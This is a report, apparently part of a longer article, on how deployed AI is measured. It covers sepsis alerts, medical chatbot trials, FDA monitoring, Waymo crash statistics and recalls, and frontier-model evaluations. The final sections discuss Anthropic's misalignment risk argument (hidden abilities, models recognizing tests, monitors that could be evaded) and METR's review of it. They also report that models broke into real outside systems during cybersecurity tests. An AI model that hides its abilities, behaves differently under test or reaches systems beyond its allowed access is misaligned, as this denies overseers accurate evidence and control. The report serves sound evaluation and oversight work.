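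The researchers also tested the model for bias by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Its performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no other major differences.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, and more than 100 health care organizations still used the first.

### Alerts that change the outcome they predict

An alert is supposed to change what staff do, which makes its accuracy hard to measure once it is in use. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If doctors respond quickly and prevent it in 5 of those 20, only 15 alerts will count as correct, and the model will appear less accurate because the staff responded well.

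Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient's organ function worsened around the time of a suspected infection. They treated an infection as suspected if a laboratory culture and antibiotics were ordered at around the same time. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both for a patient with failing kidneys and no infection. The study could then count that patient as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. It also missed patients with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated, much as errors in Amsterdam's uninvestigated welfare applications went unrecorded.

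The researchers think this had little effect on their results, because sepsis was no more common after the hospitals switched versions, and all four had already used alerts from the first version. But only the new version was sending alerts during the test, so any inflation would have favored it. Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

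These figures don't show whether the model saves lives, and the study was not designed to test that. Doing so would take a randomized trial of the alerts. Wong and colleagues cite one such trial, in an emergency department, in which a warning system that notified both pharmacists and doctors got antibiotics to patients sooner. How staff respond to an alert may matter as much as a few points of accuracy.

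### Patients and clinicians with chatbots

A sepsis model uses data the hospital has already collected, whereas a medical chatbot depends on what its user decides to type. A randomized trial led by the University of Oxford shows how much the user's input can matter. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios for the trial, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026). In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends.

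Nearly 1,300 people in the UK read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong with the patient and what the patient should do, such as see a family doctor or go to an emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which could use any other source, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots.

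| | Chatbots alone | People using the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right next step | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that people with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. A developer who had tested the chatbots without users might have expected them to nearly eliminate missed conditions.

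The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three reasons for the gap. Users often did not know which details the chatbot needed, small changes in how they asked could produce very different answers, and the chatbots mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart. An exam-style benchmark misses the first and third problems because it supplies all the relevant details and scores the answer without testing whether anyone could use it.

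The gap was much wider for identifying conditions than for choosing next steps. Better communication would have fixed only part of the problem, because the chatbots alone chose the right next step only 56% of the time, and users who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would have done no better.

The participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache can answer follow-up questions that the scenario does not cover, and may try harder. The chatbots are also several generations old, so the percentages do not describe current products. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details.

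Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, argues that medical AI needs tests with diverse, real users, just as drugs need clinical trials. But a drug stays the same during its trial, while developers may replace a chatbot before researchers can publish their results. Researchers could address this by keeping the scenarios and recruitment method ready and repeating the trial with each major model.

Clinicians may benefit more from these tools because they know which details matter. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, gave some of its clinicians an assistant built on an OpenAI model. The assistant reviewed their notes during patient visits and warned them of possible mistakes without being asked. In a 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI, clinicians with the assistant made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment than those without it. Physicians identified the errors by reading visit records.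 Error counts from real visits reflect patient care more directly than a benchmark score does, but they do not show whether patients recovered better.

Most evaluations of medical chatbots do not go even this far. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 760 evaluations of language models in health care, which found that researchers concentrated on accuracy and paid too little attention to safety and usefulness. An answer can be accurate and safe but too complicated for a patient to follow. Most of the team work for Google, which sells such models, but they conclude that benchmarks alone cannot establish how well a model performs in practice. They recommend adding automated grading and expert review, and continuing to monitor models after release. They think waiting for users to complain is unlikely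 to be enough, partly because people change what they ask as they get used to a model.

### Drift and missing diagnoses

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three kinds of change that can cause a medical model to drift after a hospital installs it:

- **Covariate shift.** The mix of patients or measurements changes, but a given set of readings still implies the same risk. A hospital might open a cancer unit or buy new scanners.
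- **Label shift.** The condition becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons, but patients who have it look the same as before.
- **Concept drift.** The same readings come to imply a different risk, for example because doctors adopt new guidelines and start treatment earlier.

A hospital can detect the first kind from the model's inputs alone. To find out whether the model has become less accurate, the hospital also needs to know which patients actually had the condition. Diagnoses may arrive weeks later, require a specialist's time or never be made. Hospitals can use substitutes such as billing codes or laboratory results, but these also contain errors, as the first version of the Epic model showed.

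According to Dolin and colleagues, hospitals often check their models by hand, at irregular intervals, and look only at average performance. An average can hide a serious problem, because a 20-percentage-point drop in accuracy for a group that makes up a tenth of patients lowers overall accuracy by only 2 points.

### Monitoring as a statistical test

Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals treat monitoring as a series of formal hypothesis tests. A hospital would first test whether its data had changed. If they had, it would test whether the model's performance had fallen by more than a tolerable amount, written τ:

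H₀ (acceptable): performance before − performance now ≤ τ

H₁ (unacceptable): performance before − performance now > τ

The hospital chooses τ in advance, on clinical grounds, and rejects H₀ only if chance is unlikely to explain the drop. If it rejects H₀, it would then identify the patient groups most affected and decide whether to retrain the model. The hospital can also test whether performance has fallen below a fixed minimum, which is useful when a regulator has set one.

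Suppose a sepsis model caught 60% of 1,000 cases before a hospital started using it, and the hospital will tolerate a drop of 5 percentage points. In the following months the model catches 50 of 100 cases, a drop of 10 points. If the true drop were exactly 5 points, chance would produce a measured drop at least this large about 17% of the time, so the hospital couldn't be confident that the model had fallen below its limit. If the model caught 500 of 1,000 cases instead, that probability would be about 1%, and the hospital could be fairly confident. If 3.5% of patients have sepsis, as at Emory, collecting 1,000 cases requires nearly 29,000 patients, which might take a small hospital years.

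Testing more often, or testing more groups, also produces more false alarms. A hospital that tests ten groups every month at the usual 5% significance level would expect up to six a year even if nothing had changed. Statistical corrections can limit false alarms, but stricter tests require even more cases to detect a real decline.

A hospital could instead let the model keep learning from new patients. That could correct drift quickly, but it needs a steady supply of diagnoses, and auditors would struggle to examine a model that keeps changing. Hypothesis tests leave the model fixed until someone decides to change it. Their main advantage over informal checks is that the hospital decides beforehand what counts as failure and knows how often the test will raise a false alarm.

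The researchers propose a method but do not report a trial of it in hospitals. It covers models that make predictions, and they say it does not yet extend to chatbots, whose free-text answers can vary from one run to the next. They also want hospitals to track treatment and patient outcomes separately, because a model can stay accurate without helping anyone.

### What the FDA requires after approval

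The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. This usually excludes general-purpose chatbots, even though many people ask them for medical advice. Device manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a product may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. The agency can also order follow-up studies of some devices, but it has no general rule requiring manufacturers to keep measuring their AI's accuracy.

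Incident reports work best when a device visibly breaks. If a model fails to flag a patient with sepsis, staff may see only a late diagnosis and have no reason to suspect the software. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) examined the FDA's database of these reports for AI devices authorized from 2010 through 2023. Much of the information was missing, and the rest was often vague, inaccurate or misleading. The reports also left out the data used to train and test the models, a source of some of the most important risks.

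Low incident counts are hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found reports of harm or malfunction for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, or their failures may be harder to notice.

Few manufacturers seem to have filled the gap voluntarily. Citing a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, Dolin and colleagues report that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review relied on what manufacturers and the FDA had reported, so some companies may have unpublished plans. Evidence that these tools benefit patients is even rarer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports that, of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorized by December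 2025, researchers could link only 34 to registered trials that followed patients forward in time. Only three had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission.

The FDA has acknowledged the problem. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), issued that September, observed that developers mostly evaluate AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. It asked manufacturers, hospitals and others six groups of questions:

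- which measures of safety and effectiveness they use, and over what period
- which monitoring tools they use, and how they divide the work between experts and software
- where their data come from, and how they deal with gaps
- what triggers a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls
- how users' behavior affects a device's performance over time
- what obstacles and incentives they have met, and how they protect privacy

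The request created no new duties, and the FDA said it was neither draft nor final guidance. In August 2026, the agency followed it with a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to the law firm Katten (2026), the paper suggests assessing such devices somewhat as medical schools assess trainee doctors, with benchmarks first and then confirmation in clinical use. It also suggests that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying language model as well as their own product, because another company may supply that model and could change it. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

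In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives. Finishing it is one of the agency's priorities for the year from October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI.

The most concrete step so far is an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use, announced on December 3, 2026, by ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that works on health care safety. ECRI had already begun looking for hospitals to help it develop a method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged hospitals that buy these devices to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline.

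## Waymo's driverless cars: crash rates against human drivers

For most medical AI, nobody has measured patient outcomes. Outcomes are easier to measure for driverless cars, because crashes are hard to miss and US companies must report them to the federal government. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a taxi service with no one in the driver's seat. In November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

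That usage metric measures demand for the service, but not the cars' safety. Waymo publishes an outcome measure for safety on its website. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The human drivers are a comparison group, which most of the Copilot evaluations lacked.

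### How Waymo builds the comparison

The basic calculation is simple:

crash rate = vehicles in crashes ÷ millions of miles driven

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's rate ÷ human rate)

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

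These rates imply that Waymo's cars were in about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have been in about 1,023. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and it counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

The human rates come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo has to make several choices to match them to its own data:

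1. **Unit.** Waymo counts vehicles in crashes, not crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An analyst who compared Waymo's cars with the first figure would make an average fleet look almost 80% more dangerous than it was.
2. **Road type.** The human rates cover passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses and exclude freeways.
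3. **Place.** Busy city centers have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.
4. **Under-reporting.** Federal researchers estimate that drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Dividing the police figure by 0.68 corrects for this and raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77. Without this step, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

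Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, because it has no good estimate of how many go unreported. Those two comparisons may therefore slightly understate its advantage.

Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo does not adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Its benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The benchmark is therefore appropriate for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace typical driving, but it does not show how they compare with a sober, attentive driver.

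Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The company also lets anyone download its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

### What independent researchers found

Waymo adds an estimate of the crashes that human drivers did not report. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by car insurers, instead removed the driverless-car crashes that a human driver would not have reported (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Its researchers read companies' descriptions of 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They found that only 22% would have been reported, even counting the doubtful cases.

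Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of the remaining crashes, over about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The close match is partly a coincidence, because the two comparisons use very different human rates for San Francisco. The last column below shows the IIHS rates divided by 0.68, which corrects them for under-reporting in the same way as Waymo's rates.

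| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, according to Waymo | Human drivers, from IIHS data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.57 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.12 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.88 |

Waymo's and the IIHS's estimates of the human crash rate agree well for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is more than three times as high for San Francisco. The IIHS estimate, by Teoh and colleagues, covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its estimate toward the streets where its cars spend most of their time. Waymo's approach is the better match in principle, but the choice strongly affects the overall result, because San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles and more than half of the 1,023 injury crashes it would expect from human drivers. Using the IIHS rates for these four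 cities would lower the overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 70%.

An earlier comparison, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), found a much smaller difference. Over their first million driverless miles in San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles, compared with 15.5 for human Uber drivers. The Waymo rate is based on only about 14 crashes, of any severity. A second set of data on human ride-hailing drivers gave 36.2 crashes per million miles, so the choice of human data mattered more than the difference between Waymo and Uber. Minor crashes are a poor basis for comparison because the counts depend so much on who records them.

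Independent researchers also agree with Waymo on which crashes its cars avoid. By Waymo's count, its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have been in. Rear-end collisions fell by only 48% and make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

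### Empty cars

Driverless taxis often travel empty, for example on the way to a pickup, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) measured how much empty cars affect comparisons of crash severity, using driverless crashes from all companies between 2021 and 2024. Among crashes serious enough to compare with police records, 44% caused an injury when someone was in the driverless car and 14% did when it was empty. For human drivers, the share was 66%. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes.

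If crashes of empty cars had injured people as often as crashes of occupied cars, there would have been about 56% more injury crashes. The same increase would lower Waymo's reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 72%. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%. This is good evidence that empty cars are not the main reason for the reduction.

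Dropping the correction for under-reporting, using the IIHS rates and treating every Waymo car as occupied would address all three objections at once. Waymo's cars would still have had about a third fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This test is harsher than the evidence warrants, since many drivers fail to report crashes.

Crash rates can also be calculated using only miles with a passenger, whereas Waymo's total includes empty miles. If half of its miles were empty, its cars would have 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, 64% below the human rate instead of 82%. Waymo does not publish the share of its miles that are empty, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual rate.

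These studies share two weaknesses. The crash rates all rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, and the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to identify from the descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Its output seems to reflect the companies' framing, which human readers may also adopt.

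### Why deaths require more miles

The rarer an event, the more miles it takes to measure its rate. Waymo made this point in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), when it had enough mileage to study minor collisions but not severe ones.

Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate *r* per mile. The probability of having none in *N* miles is e^(−*rN*). This probability falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3, so after *N* miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper limit on the rate is:

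*r* = 3 ÷ *N*

The US had 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2023. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 240 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.26 × 100 million).

That national rate is a poor benchmark for Waymo, however, because it includes freeways and rural roads and counts people instead of vehicles. The IIHS data allow a closer match. In Waymo's cities, excluding freeways, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles. The mileage needed to show that Waymo's rate is lower rises with each fatal crash:

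| Fatal crashes so far | 95% upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed to rule out the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 352 million |

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal data through 2024. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because average human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of the same result over 50 million miles.

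Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes since then. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but a fair comparison has to include it, because the human figures also include vehicles that other drivers hit.

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, saying it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its category of serious injuries includes deaths, and the published rates imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers, so at most about three of the crashes it counted were fatal. If only one was, 271 million miles would already be enough to conclude that the rate is below the human one. If two were, the result would be just short of statistical significance. Waymo could publish the count,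 even if the result is inconclusive, and let readers judge for themselves.

Building up enough miles means combining many versions of the software, which can hide a fault in one of them. If a faulty update doubled the crash rate for the latest 20 million miles, the overall rate would rise by only about 7%. Waymo acknowledges that it pools versions and says it tests each new one separately before release.

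### What companies must report

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. At first, the requirement covered any physical contact that might have caused damage. One company reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

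NHTSA amended the order effective June 16, 2025, and set minimum levels of property damage for reporting closer to those for human drivers' reports to the police. This makes the companies' data easier to compare with data on human drivers, but it makes counts from before and after the change harder to compare with each other. A company's count of reported crashes could fall sharply in mid-2025 even if its cars drove no better. Waymo's main results should be largely unaffected, because companies must still report every crash with an injury or an airbag deployment. The amendment also removed the crash's ZIP code from the form, but NHTSA restored it that September.

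The order's biggest gap is that companies do not have to report their mileage. Teoh and colleagues judged that 50 crashes involving cars from Cruise, a former rival, were serious enough to count, but without Cruise's mileage they could not tell whether that was many or few. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and could stop. Companies also often filed several reports on the same crash, and some descriptions were blacked out, so the researchers had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents by hand.

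IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) recommends that NHTSA require every company to report its monthly mileage by location, and that NHTSA mark one main record for each crash. David Harkey, IIHS's president, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but considers the present system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

### What the crash rate missed

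The federal order covers crashes, so a car can behave dangerously without appearing in the data. In March 2026 a Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such incidents rarely appear in the federal reports, according to a republished Verge article.

Recalls reveal more of this behavior. For a driverless car, a recall often means a software update, with no visit to a garage. Waymo issued three between December 2025 and June 2026:

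- Cars that had stopped for a school bus drove off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the fault).
- On faster roads, cars slowed down for flooded lanes but did not always stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).
- Cars entered freeway construction zones and drove through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that they either failed to recognize the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

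Cars must not pass a stopped school bus because a child may be crossing the road. Usually no child is, so most cars that break this rule hit nobody. A crash rate may therefore take years to reflect a fault that an engineer or a police officer could recognize the first time it happened.

### California's freeway ban

Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 because of the construction-zone problem and began to restart them on July 29, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026). The problem came back between October 1 and November 6, when Waymo's cars entered closed lanes in eight incidents, and three more followed on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

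On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV cited the cars' repeated intrusions into zones where construction workers were present. It also noted that restrictions and fixes made after similar incidents in May had not solved the problem.

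Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Waymo nevertheless stopped driverless freeway rides in every market, including outside California, and said it was working with the DMV to resume them.

Waymo has often cited its low crash rate in disputes over safety, but the 82% figure doesn't apply to this dispute because it excludes freeways. Waymo leaves them out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them.

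The absence of injuries is also weak evidence. If each of the 11 incidents had an independent chance *p* of injuring someone, the probability of no injuries would be (1 − *p*)^11. This is above 5% for any *p* up to about 24%, so the record is compatible with a risk as high as one injury in every four or five intrusions.

Nobody seems to know how often human drivers enter closed lanes, so the DMV could not have shown that Waymo's cars were worse. It had a different argument: Waymo's cars share the same software, so a fault in one is likely to be present in the others, whereas one person driving into a construction zone is little reason to expect thousands of others to do the same. This fault had also returned after the company tried to correct it.

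Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo announced two more recalls on November 20. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. By November 30, Waymo had used new software to fix one problem and was still working on the other, according to Rivers. Its cars were still carrying passengers on city streets, and it was testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

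The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has set no date and published no numerical standard. If the DMV required Waymo to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they meet, then by the rule for rare events the cars would need to meet about 3,000 closures in a row without entering one.

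## Frontier language models: benchmarks, safety evaluations and outside review

Waymo's cars all do the same job, so analysts can count crashes per mile. The most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, have no comparable unit of use. People ask the same model to write poems, fix software and explain a rash, and developers use their newest models in their own research before outsiders can try them. Success at one of these tasks poorly predicts success at the others. Safety researchers also worry about catastrophes that have never happened and so have no past rate to measure.

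Developers and outside testers therefore rely on four kinds of indirect evidence:

| | What happens | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmark | Testers score the model on tasks with known answers | The model can do tasks like these | Whether it does them reliably in real use |
| Test of dangerous capability | The model attempts something harmful, such as breaking into a practice network, often with its safeguards off | The model cannot yet do serious harm of this kind | What it would do if it could |
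| Behavior test | Testers put the model in situations where it could deceive, cheat or cause harm | The model rarely misbehaves in situations like these | Whether it behaves the same way outside tests |
| Risk report | The developer combines test results, monitoring and judgment | The overall risk is acceptably low | Whether the evidence is complete and the judgment sound |

OpenAI's tests for sycophancy and for responses to suicidal users measure behavior. A model can score very well on a capability benchmark and still deceive people. Conversely, a model that would attack any network it could poses little danger as a hacker if it lacks the ability to break in.

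### Average and consistent performance

Capability benchmarks usually report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that average can hide. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and 18 models each answered every question six times without tools.

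The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try. The researchers then asked how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 86%.

| | One try | Four tries at one question, all correct | 16 tries across a family, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
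| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by less than 7 percentage points on one try but by more than 29 points when every answer must be right.

Two models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose both are right 97% of the time. One always fails the same 3 questions out of 100, so it answers the other 97 correctly 16 times in a row. The other makes mistakes at random, so its chance of answering any given question correctly 16 times in a row is 0.97^16, or 61%. An operator can test the first model to find the questions it fails, then send those to a person. The second model could fail any question, including ones it has answered correctly before.

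Real models fall between these extremes. If the top five had made their mistakes at random, they would have scored about 60% on the stricter measure instead of 86%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed every time, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

The stricter measure is deliberately harsh. The researchers estimate it from six answers by calculating the chance that four picked at random would all be correct. If five of the six are correct, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no mistake, so the question scores 33%. A single mistake in 24 answers therefore lowers a whole family's score from 100% to 33%. Refusals also count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on only 1.6% of tries, but it would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0% if refusals and a few unfinished answers had counted as correct.

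The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so these error rates do not represent everyday use. Of the 18 models they tested, 16 came out after the questions were finished, so the selection did not target those models. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who uses a model only for text would probably see fewer errors.

The results also don't show that models are less reliable than people. People were right 91% of the time on the 136 questions they tried, less often than the top models. If people made mistakes at random at that rate, they would get 16 questions in a row right only about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher because some questions are harder than others, but Kelly and colleagues did not test whether people are consistent.

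Using a second model to check the first may help less than it seems, because models from different companies often fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant, although the other three variants caused few problems.

Sixteen correct answers in a row do not establish how a model behaves at its worst, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%, by the same reasoning as for rare crashes. That rate may be tolerable when the task is counting mugs, but if a failure could cause a catastrophe, testers would need to rule out rates thousands of times lower, which they cannot easily do through repeated testing alone.

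### When models outgrow the tests

One way around this problem is to show that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, which tests of dangerous capability aim to do. Testers often remove the model's safeguards to find the limit of what it can do. If it still fails after they have tried hard to get its best performance, the developer has a strong argument that it is safe in that respect.

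This argument holds only while the model fails the tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for one danger, the automation of AI research, have saturated, meaning models now do too well on them for the results to be informative. A saturated test can't distinguish a model slightly above the danger level from one far above it.

Outside reviews by METR, which ran the programming trials, show the effect. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, after Anthropic had shared extensive private data, METR reviewed the same topic in the company's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought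 it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

When a developer can no longer rely on inability, it has to argue that the model would not cause a catastrophe or that safeguards would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes this argument for misalignment, which means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The argument has several steps:

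1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would do little harm.
3. It is very unlikely that Anthropic has overlooked severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior in general.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations may have escaped notice, but the expected harm from it is low.
5. Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the problems in steps 2 and 4. They are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the problem in step 3.

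For the third step, the company draws on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, how it trained the current models, and behavior tests. It says it could be wrong if models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, if their abilities or tendencies change suddenly as they grow, or if they recognize tests more often than it thinks.

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's August 2026 report raised the rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

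### METR's review of the argument

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented, and says the changes did not affect its conclusions.

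The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the models' training or the company's safeguards. Their main reason may therefore not hold for more capable models. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned and a 1% chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe, and that the safeguards have a 20% chance of failing. If these are independent, the combined risk is 0.02%. If a more capable successor has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 1%, even though its training and the safeguards are no worse.

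Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. An assessment is informative only if its result would probably have been different if the risk had been higher. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the company would conclude "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A conclusion of "low" should then reduce the reader's estimate only to about 8.6%.

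Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these examples led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company may have good reasons to withhold such examples, since they could help someone evade its monitors, but in this case the omission also made the company look better by giving public readers too favorable a view of its safeguards.

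### What the 2026 test incidents revealed

Reviewers who rely on a company's documents can't find problems that the company has missed. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered several problems it had missed, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had reached another company's systems during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the disclosure led Anthropic to check more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three outside organizations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

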